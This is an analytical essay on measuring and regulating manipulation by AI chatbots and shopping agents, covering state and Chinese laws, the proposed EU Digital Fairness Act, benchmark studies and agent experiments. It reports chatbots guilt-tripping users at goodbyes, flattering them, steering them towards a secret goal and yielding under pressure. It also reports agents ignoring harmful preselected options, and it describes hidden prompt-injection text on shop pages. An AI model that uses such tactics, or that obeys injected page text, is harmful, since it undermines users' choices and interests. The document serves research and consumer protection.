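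Washington's HB 2225 contains an effect test. It targets techniques that "cause" a chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user, including simulated distress at a goodbye. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that the duty applies if the operator knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed to minors. The listed techniques also include prompting users to return for emotional support, which could cover some of the notifications that a count of turns would miss.

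The Connecticut General Assembly's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), adds intent as a criterion by covering manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction" with a minor. Its examples include simulating loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, and making statements designed to discourage a break. The act does not specify whose intention counts, which could matter if nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words.

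None of these clauses clearly covers the fear-of-missing-out tactic. A chatbot that promises one more secret expresses no distress and need not make the user feel guilty, though Connecticut's law might treat the promise as discouraging a break. Emotional neglect fits all three laws well, but it appeared in only about a fifth of the manipulative replies in De Freitas's audit. The clauses also protect only minors, and all the experiments' participants were adults.

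China's approach is broader. In late December 2025, the government published draft rules on AI that imitates human personalities, which Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. The draft required providers to offer a convenient exit and stop when a user asked to leave. It also required them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

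The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that they prohibit inducing emotional dependency or addiction and using emotional manipulation to induce "unreasonable decisions". The article does not mention the draft's exit and reminder duties, so the final rules may differ from the draft on those points.

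Some companies removed companions altogether around that date. Maynard reports in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Tencent's Yuanbao removed its companion chatbots on 30 June, and that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen planned to remove theirs on 15 July. The timing suggests that the rules contributed, but it does not show which duty the companies found hardest to meet.

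### What an inspector could test

Reminder duties are the easiest to test. An inspector can set up an account with a child's age, keep a conversation going and record when the notices appear. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that California and Oregon require a notice for minors every three hours that suggests a break. Washington requires a notice for minors every hour, but it doesn't have to suggest a break.

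Connecticut requires notices every hour for minors and every three hours for adults if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. An operator can instead keep a written notice on the screen throughout. Inspectors would still have to decide what counts as continuous use, including whether the clock keeps running or restarts when someone stops typing for half an hour.

These notices may be easy to verify but of limited use. In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that nearly all users know they are talking to AI, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding socially. A suggestion to take a break does address how long people stay, but De Freitas and colleagues found that one message could prolong a conversation after just five minutes, long before any of these reminders would appear.

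Inspectors could also test the Chinese draft's exit duty by checking that an exit button exists and that pressing it stops the service. A step count could help show whether the exit is convenient. It can't settle whether a chatbot's plea to stay "obstructs" a user who can still press the button, because that depends on how the word is interpreted.

Compliance with the American rules on goodbyes takes more work to check. An inspector would have to say goodbye repeatedly from a minor's account and classify each reply, as De Freitas and colleagues did. In Oregon, those replies could be direct evidence of the prohibited messages. In Washington, an agency might also need to show that the technique prolonged an emotional relationship, and in Connecticut it would need evidence of what the technique was intended to do.

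Even in Oregon, one pleading message would not necessarily prove a violation. Oregon and Washington require "reasonable measures" to prevent such messages, and Connecticut requires measures that meet or exceed industry standards. An operator could argue that its safeguards worked nearly every time, but a high rate of pleading messages across many conversations would undermine that defence. An industry standard would be a weak benchmark if most companion apps sent them.

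Other duties are too vague to check against a transcript. Connecticut tells operators not to foster "inappropriate emotional dependence" in minors, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the state does not define the term. China's ban on inducing dependency raises a similar difficulty. An inspector would need evidence of how people's lives and relationships changed over weeks or months, and evidence that the chatbot caused the change.

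Who enforces the rules also affects how useful a measure is. California, Oregon and Washington allow private lawsuits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), while in Connecticut only the attorney general can enforce the companion rules. California lets people injured by violations claim at least $1,000 per violation. A family could count missing reminders in a child's chat history, but without test accounts or company records it would struggle to show that an operator's safeguards against pleading messages from the chatbot were inadequate.

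### An off switch and a human to talk to

In the European debate on digital fairness, some have proposed letting people switch off features that encourage compulsive use. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper from the digital rights network EDRi, proposed that features that encourage people to spend time or money be off by default. It also proposed presuming an addictive design unfair if it removes "disengagement cues" or uses emotional profiling. EDRi published the paper before the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act.

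An off switch is simple for autoplay or endless scrolling because the rest of the service can work without them. It would also work well for a companion chatbot's daily rewards and unprompted notifications. A plea at the end of a conversation is harder to turn off separately because the same model writes everything else the chatbot says. A company could still offer a setting that instructs the model to accept goodbyes immediately. An inspector could test it by sending the same goodbyes with the setting on and off and comparing the number of hooks and appeals.

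Whether a European rule of this kind would apply to such messages depends on how the rule defines a feature. A goodbye is a natural stopping point, so a chatbot that keeps ignoring it arguably removes a disengagement cue in EDRi's sense. But a rule that listed only familiar devices such as autoplay would probably not cover this behaviour. The case for covering chatbots is stronger if authorities can treat a chatbot's messages as part of how a trader operates its interface, which Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act may allow.

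A right to reach a human would be more useful for customer service. EU Directive 2023/2673, which also introduced the withdrawal button, already lets consumers buying financial services at a distance ask for human intervention if the trader uses online tools such as chatbots. Extending that right to other services could help someone whose refund or cancellation has stalled because a chatbot keeps suggesting alternatives.

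Companion chatbot laws would often not cover a customer who asks a service chatbot for a person. California's law excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service, and Connecticut's has a similar exclusion for those not marketed as companions. Yet a request for a person is in some ways easier to measure than a goodbye, because it has a definite end point. An inspector could count the messages between "I want to speak to a person" and the moment a staff member joins, and record how often the chatbot offers something else after the customer repeats the request.

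A right to human contact would do little for someone who only wants to stop talking to a companion chatbot. They don't need help to leave, and transferring them to an employee would add another conversation to end. The right could still matter if they wanted to cancel a paid plan or delete their account and could only do so through the chatbot.

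## Can manipulative wording be measured?

A goodbye gives an inspector a place to start counting, but most manipulation in conversation has no such marker. A chatbot can flatter people into trusting it, describe one option more warmly than another, leave out a fact that would have changed their minds, or make them feel guilty, all within a reply they would have received anyway. The wording also varies from user to user, so an inspector can't assume from one screenshot that everybody saw the same thing.

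Researchers have defined manipulative tactics and tested how often chatbots use them. In a few cases, they have also tested how the tactics affect people. The results depend heavily on who plays the user and who grades the replies.

### What carries over from websites

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) describes 37 dark patterns in five groups. The researchers wrote the May 2026 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington. They began with published lists of patterns from websites, games, robots and other technology and kept those that could apply to chatbots. This method was bound to produce mostly familiar patterns, although many look different in conversation.

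| Group | A pattern known from elsewhere | How it can appear in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Getting people to share more than they intended | Follow-up questions that draw out personal details |
| Informationally misleading design | Making one option easier or more prominent | A pop-up about taking a break, with a large button for continuing |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Infinite scrolling | Replies that end with another question or a teaser |
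| False social and emotional connection | Confirmshaming | A claim that the user is neglecting the chatbot |
| Incentivised and coercive monetisation | Disguised advertising | Unlabelled sponsored recommendations |

Some of these still involve screen design. When ChatGPT suggested a break after a long session, "Keep chatting" was a large black button, while the option to stop was small text reading "This was helpful". An inspector can assess this prompt the same way as a cookie banner.

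The report's main example of a new pattern is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Hallucinations, false statements that AI models present as fact, arguably belong in the same category. Unlike a shop, which has to write a false claim before publishing it, a chatbot can produce one that nobody at the company has seen. Joshi and colleagues include such behaviour whether or not anyone intended it.

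The list also includes things that companies could do but may not be doing. For example, Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies deliberately target users at vulnerable moments. Some of the behaviour they did observe looks harmless. ChatGPT and Claude answered a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions and the user's budget, and Joshi and colleagues classify this as a dark pattern. An interior designer would ask the same questions, and the researchers accept that such questions can be helpful. Finding a listed pattern in a transcript is therefore not enough to establish manipulation.

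### AI models as users and graders

To find out how often chatbots use these tactics, researchers usually build a benchmark, a standard set of tests that they give to several models. DarkBench (2025), an early benchmark for dark patterns, tested for six behaviours: favouring particular brands, trying to retain users, sycophancy, implying human feelings or experiences, changing content in ways the user had not asked for, and producing harmful material. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that DarkBench's creators wrote examples by hand, expanded the set with an AI model, and used AI to grade the replies.

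*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that DarkBench found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. Those models are now at least a year and a half old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. DarkBench graded the reply to a single prompt, which is enough to catch an unrequested product recommendation but would miss a chatbot that behaves well at first and gives in when the user insists.

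Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. *CogManip* (2026) collected 13,000 four-turn dialogues with 13 models and scored each for 15 manipulation strategies. Another AI model played the human user, and the benchmark also rated how well this simulated user resisted. That rating resembles an effect test, but it measures the effect on software, which may be much easier or harder to influence than a person.

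*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of results. The study tested ten models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns each. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, played the users, either teenagers or adults. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then read each conversation and decided whether a particular behaviour had occurred. Both models were also among the ten tested.

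Overall, the models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests designed to provoke it. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 68.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, at 29.8%. ImpactBench also covers topics such as medical advice and schoolwork, so these are not rates of manipulation. Its tests for emotional dependence are more relevant. In those, the models avoided the harmful behaviours only 35.0% of the time, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided them 59.7% of the time.

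The results for individual behaviours are harder to interpret. The models avoided excessive flattery in 36.7% of conversations, and pet names and other terms of endearment in 13.3%. They avoided encouraging the user to continue or come back in only one conversation out of 60 (1.7%). It seems more likely that this criterion also catches ordinary offers of further help than that all ten models manipulate almost everyone they talk to. A regulator could not use a test that nearly every chatbot fails because it offers more help.

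The simulated users also had secret instructions to provoke the harmful behaviour and to change tactics if the model deflected them. Experts rated the pressure on the model as significant or extreme in 71% of a sample of 86 conversations. In one conversation, a simulated user who was upset with a sister asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than she did. The model first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed the point, it called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". ImpactBench is useful for showing how models behave under such pressure, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

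A single prompt would also have missed what happened in that exchange. In another conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help deciding whether to accept a job offer in another city. The model first gave a balanced framework for comparing the options. When the user was frustrated, it told them to "Turn down this offer", then said it had been too certain and returned to discussing trade-offs. A grader who saw only the first or last reply would have found nothing wrong.

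But longer conversations are harder to repeat. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues dealt with this by fixing what the simulated user would try to do at certain turns, such as mentioning a deadline, while leaving the wording open. When they ran the same scenarios several times, pairs of conversations differed 6.1% of the time in the planned objectives they covered, compared with 18.9% without the fixed points.

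Even so, many of the detailed comparisons rest on small samples. Models claimed to have thoughts or feelings about the user more often with teenagers than with adults, by 10 percentage points, which matters for the new state laws protecting minors from companion chatbots. But each age group had only 30 conversations per behaviour, so the difference amounts to three conversations.

### How well graders agree

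An AI grader can read thousands of transcripts in the time an official needs for a few. For its verdicts to be useful as evidence, they have to be consistent when it grades the same transcript again, and they have to agree with those of competent people. GPT-5.6 Luna was fairly consistent. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had it grade 240 conversations three times each, it reached the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of them.

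They also recruited 19 outside experts, in fields such as psychology and communication, to grade a sample. The experts' majority verdict matched the AI grader's in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since there were only two possible verdicts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this with the formula *κ* = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance. With *p* at 0.833 and *e* at about 0.5, kappa is 0.667, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing.

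The experts agreed much less with one another. For four of the criteria, four or five experts graded the same conversations, and any two of them agreed 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. Comparing an AI grader with the majority hides this disagreement, because when the experts split three to two, a grader that sides with the three is counted as agreeing with the experts. A company challenging a finding would presumably call the two dissenting experts as witnesses.

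The coders in the farewell study agreed far more closely, but they only had to spot six specific tactics in a single reply. People will probably agree more often on whether a chatbot mentioned a product nobody had asked about than on whether it respected the user's autonomy. Narrow questions produce repeatable measurements, but each covers only a small part of what people mean by manipulation.

A grader that works well on one subject may also fail on another. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) checked their AI grader against human annotations of 499 chatbot replies. They had validated it only for conversations about public policy, so they didn't use it to count manipulative tactics in conversations about health and finance.

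### What a chatbot leaves out

Omission is harder to grade than flattery or appeals to guilt because the transcript doesn't show what was left out. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and the passenger is legally entitled to a cash refund. The airline's support chatbot has hidden instructions to offer a voucher and to mention the refund only if the customer asks. It apologises, offers the voucher and issues it as soon as the passenger accepts. Every sentence is true and the exchange takes a minute, so the service would look excellent if judged by the number of steps.

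An inspector who knows the law could still measure this omission. They could describe the same cancelled flight to the chatbot 100 times, count the replies that mention the refund, and then ask about refunds directly to see whether the chatbot has the information. If it mentions the refund in 4 of the first 100 conversations and explains it correctly whenever asked, a lack of information does not explain the omission. The inspector could establish the omission without seeing the hidden instructions, although the instructions would help explain it.

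This works because the law specifies what the customer ought to learn. For some behaviours, ImpactBench similarly defines something helpful that a reply should contain and records whether it is there. One group of tests checked whether models give people the context and trade-offs they need to decide for themselves, and the models did so 47.1% of the time. But someone had to decide which trade-offs were worth mentioning, since a chatbot can't include every relevant fact without burying the important ones. The law settles this in areas such as refunds and cancellation rights, but elsewhere there may be no agreed list to check a reply against.

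### How often a tactic appears and how well it works

Benchmarks measure what chatbots write, but not whether it influences anyone. The Google DeepMind study measured both, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal of moving them towards one side. Others read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told them so at the end.

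One version of the chatbot was told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The other had the same secret goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or invent facts. In the policy conversations, the first version used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, and the second in 8.8%. Giving a model something to promote was therefore enough to produce some manipulative wording, even when it was told to be truthful.

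The version with manipulative instructions was more than three times as likely to use manipulative tactics, but it was not consistently more effective. On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views people already held, but no better at reversing them or getting people to invest their bonus. On health, it reversed people's preferences more often. The results also differed by country, particularly between India and the other two.

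People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The farewell study found a similar mismatch, since the tactic that kept people longest was one of the less common ones.

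The number of manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for evidence of harm. This matters under the EU's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The count is much more useful under a law like Oregon's, which targets certain messages to minors whatever their effect. Akbulut and colleagues would also treat an unsuccessful attempt as a harm, because it is meant to get around a person's judgement. On that view, a regulator could reasonably prohibit guilt-tripping even if it rarely works.

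The experiments are also limited as tests of effect, because the study's measure of success includes changes of opinion caused by good arguments as well as those caused by manipulation. Comparing the chatbots with the cards shows how much a persuasive conversation adds to one-sided reading material. Comparing the two chatbots comes closer to isolating the tactics, but the second version also used some of them. No group talked to a chatbot with no side to promote, which would have been the most natural equivalent of a neutral cookie banner.

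Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the model used more manipulative tactics with them than with real people. Benchmarks that rely on simulated users may therefore overstate how often such tactics appear in practice.

### Noticing and resisting

Regulators could ask people about manipulative wording if people could reliably recognise it. To test whether they can, Shi and colleagues showed 34 people 11 short scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply to the same request. They asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

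| Manipulative reply | Participants who recognised it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotional and sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Favouring a brand | 31 |
| Claiming false professional authority | 29 |
| Padding the conversation | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Concealing the sources of its training data | 15 |

The paper gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, which conflicts with its statement that people recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, or 68%. The differences between patterns are more informative than either figure. People noticed when a chatbot broke an obvious social rule, such as posing as a licensed counsellor, but often missed behaviour they expected from a friendly assistant. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and one participant called the reply "heart-warming".

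These rates probably overstate how much people notice in everyday use. The participants were all under 30 and used chatbots regularly, they had a neutral reply for comparison, and the researchers had just asked them to look for manipulation.

People recognized manipulation far less often in live conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns at set points. Participants could flag anything that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of these messages. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of the sycophantic cases.

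The experiment mainly tested warnings. AI Watchdog is a browser tool that uses a separate AI model to monitor the conversation and an animated dog to alert the user to possible manipulation. One group had no warnings. The other four received either a briefing about dark patterns beforehand or an alert when one appeared, and in each case some people also had to write a response.

Only the immediate alert with no required response significantly reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed, from 71.7% to 53.7%. With a required written response, the share was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the other warnings. But it doesn't support the idea that making people stop and write something, a form of protective friction, works better than a simple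 alert.

The successful alerts did not make people more likely to flag manipulation or to report noticing it afterwards. People can apparently resist a recommendation without identifying what was wrong with it. Conversely, in an experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people who correctly realised that a shopping assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. In another experiment, fewer than a quarter of shoppers noticed the steering, and labelling the promoted products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce its effect. An inspector could easily check whether a chatbot displays such a label, but the chatbot could comply with a disclosure rule and remain just as persuasive.

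## What should a choice-architecture standard for AI agents cover?

Rules for manipulative websites assume that a person reads the screen, clicks and makes the final choice. When an AI agent shops for someone, software may do all of this, and the person may not see what they have bought until it arrives.

Who could be manipulated depends on what the agent is doing. A shop's own assistant works for the shop and sells to the user, so it could manipulate the user with the same flattery, pressure and omissions as any other chatbot.

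An independent shopping agent chooses for the user. It can still manipulate them, for example by asking them to approve something from a slanted shortlist. But if it buys without asking, the user makes no choice to distort. The risk then is disloyalty, such as picking a worse vacuum cleaner because its manufacturer pays the agent's provider. This leaves the user worse off, but it doesn't fit well under definitions of manipulation that require subverting someone's decision-making.

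The same agent also encounters dark patterns on other companies' websites. A website's owner can use them to steer the agent into mistakenly buying insurance that the user doesn't want but has to pay for.

| What the agent is doing | Who or what could be steered | Who gains | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling to the user | The user | The shop that runs the agent | What the agent tells the user |
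| Choosing for the user | The user, if the agent asks for approval | A seller that pays the agent's provider, and the provider | The agent's choices and the provider's contracts |
| Using another company's website | The agent | The website's owner | The page, including code that people don't see |

One product can do all of these things. A marketplace's assistant might promote the marketplace's own brand while also choosing among thousands of other sellers. It therefore makes more sense to base a standard on what an agent does in a given purchase than on what its maker calls it.

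### The European proposal on automated buying

The proposed Digital Fairness Act directly addresses agents that sell to users or choose for them. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a commentary by the law firm William Fry, this includes AI systems under human oversight and any software that can reorder household supplies unprompted. Dolejš, in the Czech news report *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the definition is separate from the EU AI Act's, so it may also cover shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A provider could not avoid the rules by saying its product isn't AI or by making users approve every purchase.

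Article 26 applies to businesses that offer such systems to consumers, whether as a shop's own assistant or an independent agent. The first time someone uses the agent, they must choose how much it may do alone. They can confirm every contract it proposes, confirm only contracts that meet criteria they set (such as those above a certain price), or let it buy without confirmation. They can change this setting at any time, and the business must send them a lasting record of their choice. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must give the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Users keep their consumer rights even if they let the agent buy without asking.

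These are mostly design tests. An inspector can open a new account, check that the choice appears, and see whether the agent respects it. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, any breach of the Act's digital fairness chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not have to prove that the breach affected anyone's decisions. The European Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements.

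But the screen that offers the three settings has its own choice architecture. A provider that earns more when people buy more could put "Never ask me" on a large green button and describe the other settings as slow. Once the user has chosen, it could also put the setting several menus deep. Counting steps works well here because a person does the clicking. A good standard would require that switching to more confirmations take no more steps than switching to fewer.

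Article 27 relaxes some duties to provide information when software acts for both buyer and seller. Article 26 does not cover financial services, so an agent that took out a loan for its user would not have to offer these three settings, although a mistake with a loan could cost far more than one in an ordinary shop.

In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions to the proposal, law professor Christoph Busch welcomes the rules on shopping agents, which neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act covers. Britain has so far focused on explaining how its existing laws apply to personal AI agents, in a joint statement four regulators published in October 2026 (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026).

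### One purchase under each setting

The strictest rule in Article 26 applies when an agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent must then disclose this and get the user's confirmation, whatever setting the user has chosen.

Suppose Lena asks her agent to find a cordless vacuum cleaner for no more than €200, and it picks one that costs €140. If she has chosen the middle setting, she has told the agent to ask her about anything over €150.

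| Lena's setting | The provider receives no commission | The shop pays the provider a commission |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | The agent states the price and seller, then waits for her approval | The agent also discloses the commission, then waits for her approval |
| Confirm only above €150 | The agent buys it | The agent discloses the commission and waits for her approval |
| Never confirm | The agent buys it | The agent discloses the commission and waits for her approval |

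At €170, the middle setting would require her approval even without a commission.

The rule adds protective friction where the agent's provider has a reason to be disloyal. It also gives providers a reason to avoid commissions, because an agent that earns none can complete a purchase without interrupting the user. William Fry's commentary describes this as "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". But people who can't afford a subscription may end up with agents funded by commissions, which would have to interrupt them much more often.

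Lena can miss a better offer even if the agent discloses its commission. The agent could disclose that it earns €10 on the €140 vacuum cleaner and ask for her approval, without mentioning that another shop sells an equally good one for €125 and pays no commission. The airline chatbot creates the same problem when it offers a voucher and leaves out the refund. A stronger rule would also require the agent to show the best option that earns its provider nothing, although somebody would have to decide what "best" means.

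Users' own criteria can also fail to protect them. A €14 monthly subscription is below Lena's €150 limit, but it costs €168 over a year. A standard could prevent this by applying price limits to the full cost of a contract over its minimum term, or over a year if it renews automatically.

The conflict rule is less clear for a shop's own assistant. The shop profits from every sale, so its assistant arguably always has a conflict of interest and would have to ask each time. But shoppers expect a shop to favour its own goods, and if that counts as a conflict, the other two settings are pointless for such assistants. Someone who reorders washing powder from the same shop every month could reasonably find the extra step useless.

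Inspectors would also have trouble telling when the rule applies. They can see whether an agent discloses a commission, but if it discloses none, they would usually need the provider's contracts or accounts to know whether there was one.

### Agents on manipulative websites

The main experiment on agents and dark patterns, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites that imitated shops, social networks and video services. Each website contained one dark pattern and a realistic task, such as buying a product. The researchers tested six agents. Four were general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that operated a browser through additional software. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were commercial agents built to operate computers. The agents could give up on a task if they got stuck or chose not to continue.

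Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided ten patterns and fell for six. Operator avoided eleven and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Claude Computer Use avoided ten, asked about four and fell for two. These models are now far behind the best available, so the kinds of mistakes they made are more useful than their failure rates, which are weak evidence about current agents.

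The researchers also gave the same tasks to 22 people. Each person did eight alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator and could reject what it did. The table shows some of the results, and its figures for agents cover five of the six.

| Dark pattern | Agents that avoided it | Agents that asked the user | Agents that fell for it | People alone who avoided it | People overseeing Operator who avoided it |
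|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Wording that shames the user | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An item slipped into the basket | 2 | 0 | 3 | 70% | 100% |
| A harmful preselected option | 0 | 2 | 3 | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 1 | 2 | 2 | 46% | 82% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 3 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20% | 33% |

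Shaming, false urgency and claims about what other shoppers were doing did not work on any of the six agents. This is a weak argument for leaving such choices to software, because the agents rarely detected the manipulation, and none recognised more than six of the 16 patterns. They often avoided a manipulative offer only because they had taken the first or cheapest suitable option, and a seller who knew this could put the overpriced product first.

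Agents did not always act when they noticed something suspicious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both saw that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, but left it that way because the task didn't require them to untick it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also saw a duplicate item in the basket and still went on to the checkout. In contrast, 70% of the people working alone noticed the unwanted item and removed it.

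Overseeing an agent helped people, but less than the paper's text implies. The text reports improvements in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the results show only ten. Everybody avoided four of the patterns in both conditions, and people did worse with the agent on the other two. On average, people avoided 72% of the patterns alone and 85% when overseeing Operator. They often avoided a pattern by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, which prevented the harm but left the shopping unfinished.

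The five patterns on which Operator stopped to ask the user are especially relevant to Article 26. On those five, people overseeing it avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average, compared with 98% on the other eleven. These were also the patterns people found hardest on their own, and only about eleven people saw each one in each condition. Still, handing a decision back to users doesn't protect them much if they can't spot the manipulation either.

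Oversight also narrowed what people looked at. Several admitted they had paid attention only to the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." A confirmation screen that shows a single product would have the same weakness.

### The steps an agent takes and the steps it skips

The number of steps matters for people because they get tired, bored or distracted. If a cancellation process has twelve steps and 5% of the people who reach each step give up there, about 46% will never finish. An agent that fails at only 0.2% of steps will fail to cancel only about 2% of the time, so the length of the process hardly matters to its user.

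The experiment's preselected boxes show the opposite problem. Unticking a box takes one click, so it is a trivial burden by step count. Yet three agents left the box ticked because they could finish the task without unticking it. An agent may complete any number of steps that its task requires but skip a single step that would protect its user. A standard for agents should therefore cover whether finishing the task requires a decision about the protective option, for example through a question that the buyer must answer before paying.

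Visual prominence has a similar weakness. Some agents read a page's underlying code, where a pale grey "decline" link may be as noticeable as a bright "accept" button. Others work from screenshots but may not respond to the same visual cues as people. A rule about button size protects people who look at the page but can't ensure that an agent treats the two options equally.

If long processes no longer keep customers, one obvious alternative for companies is to block agents. A CAPTCHA may take a person a few seconds and add only one step, but it could stop an agent completely. A company could let agents sign up for a subscription, then show them a CAPTCHA when they try to cancel. Signing up and cancelling might take nearly the same number of clicks, and a human inspector testing both would find little wrong.

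A symmetry rule could require any company that lets agents buy to let the same agents cancel, with the same checks. An inspector could test compliance by sending one agent through both processes. The rule would need some exceptions, since an extra identity check can protect a customer whose agent someone else has taken over. A company could also comply by blocking agents entirely, so the rule wouldn't give anyone a right to use an agent.

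A website can also mislead an agent by including instructions in a page that the agent may mistake for part of its task, a technique called prompt injection. Researchers usually treat this as a security attack rather than a dark pattern, because it targets the way the software processes text. A shop could use a milder version, such as a line in the page's code that describes the shop's most expensive product as the best match for every request. People viewing the page wouldn't see it, and neither would an inspector who relied on screenshots.

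European law may not clearly cover such a page. The Act's general ban on manipulative interfaces refers to *consumers* and their economic behaviour. An authority could argue that the page distorted the behaviour of a consumer whose agent bought the wrong product. The shop could reply that the consumer never saw the page and made no decision about it. Lawmakers could settle this by stating that misleading an agent counts as misleading the consumer it acts for.

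### Testing what an agent chooses

Effect tests are much easier to run with agents. Testing a website requires hundreds of people, but an inspector can run an agent through the same purchase hundreds of times at little cost. The user's instructions also provide part of the baseline. If Lena asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with at least a four-star rating, anyone can check whether the agent bought it.

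To test whether position influences an agent's choices, an inspector could build a mock shop with ten products that differ only in name, shuffle them before each run, and have the agent buy one product in each of 200 runs. An agent that ignored position would choose the first product about 20 times, and very rarely more than 35. The inspector could then label one product "sponsored" or "recommended", move the label at random between runs, and see whether the agent chose the labeled product more often.

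The same method could detect disloyalty. An inspector could give an agent pairs of equally suitable products, one from a seller that pays the agent's provider and one from a seller that doesn't. An unexplained preference for the paying sellers would justify demanding the provider's records. It would not prove that the payments caused the preference, since those sellers might have better delivery times or clearer product pages. A provider might also try to recognise the mock shop and have its agent behave better there, so inspectors would need to run some tests on real websites.

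Such tests work best for products with clear specifications. If someone asks an agent for a nice present for their mother, there is no correct answer to compare its choice with. Repeated runs could still show that a label or a position changes the choice, but not whether the change made it worse.

These tests are valuable because disclosure alone may do little to protect shoppers, as the experiment with "Sponsored" labels suggests. It would be better to know whether payments change an agent's recommendations than to rely on shoppers to correct for any influence.

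### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to send an agent

An agent needs access to an online shop before it can encounter dark patterns there. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its shop. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's website.

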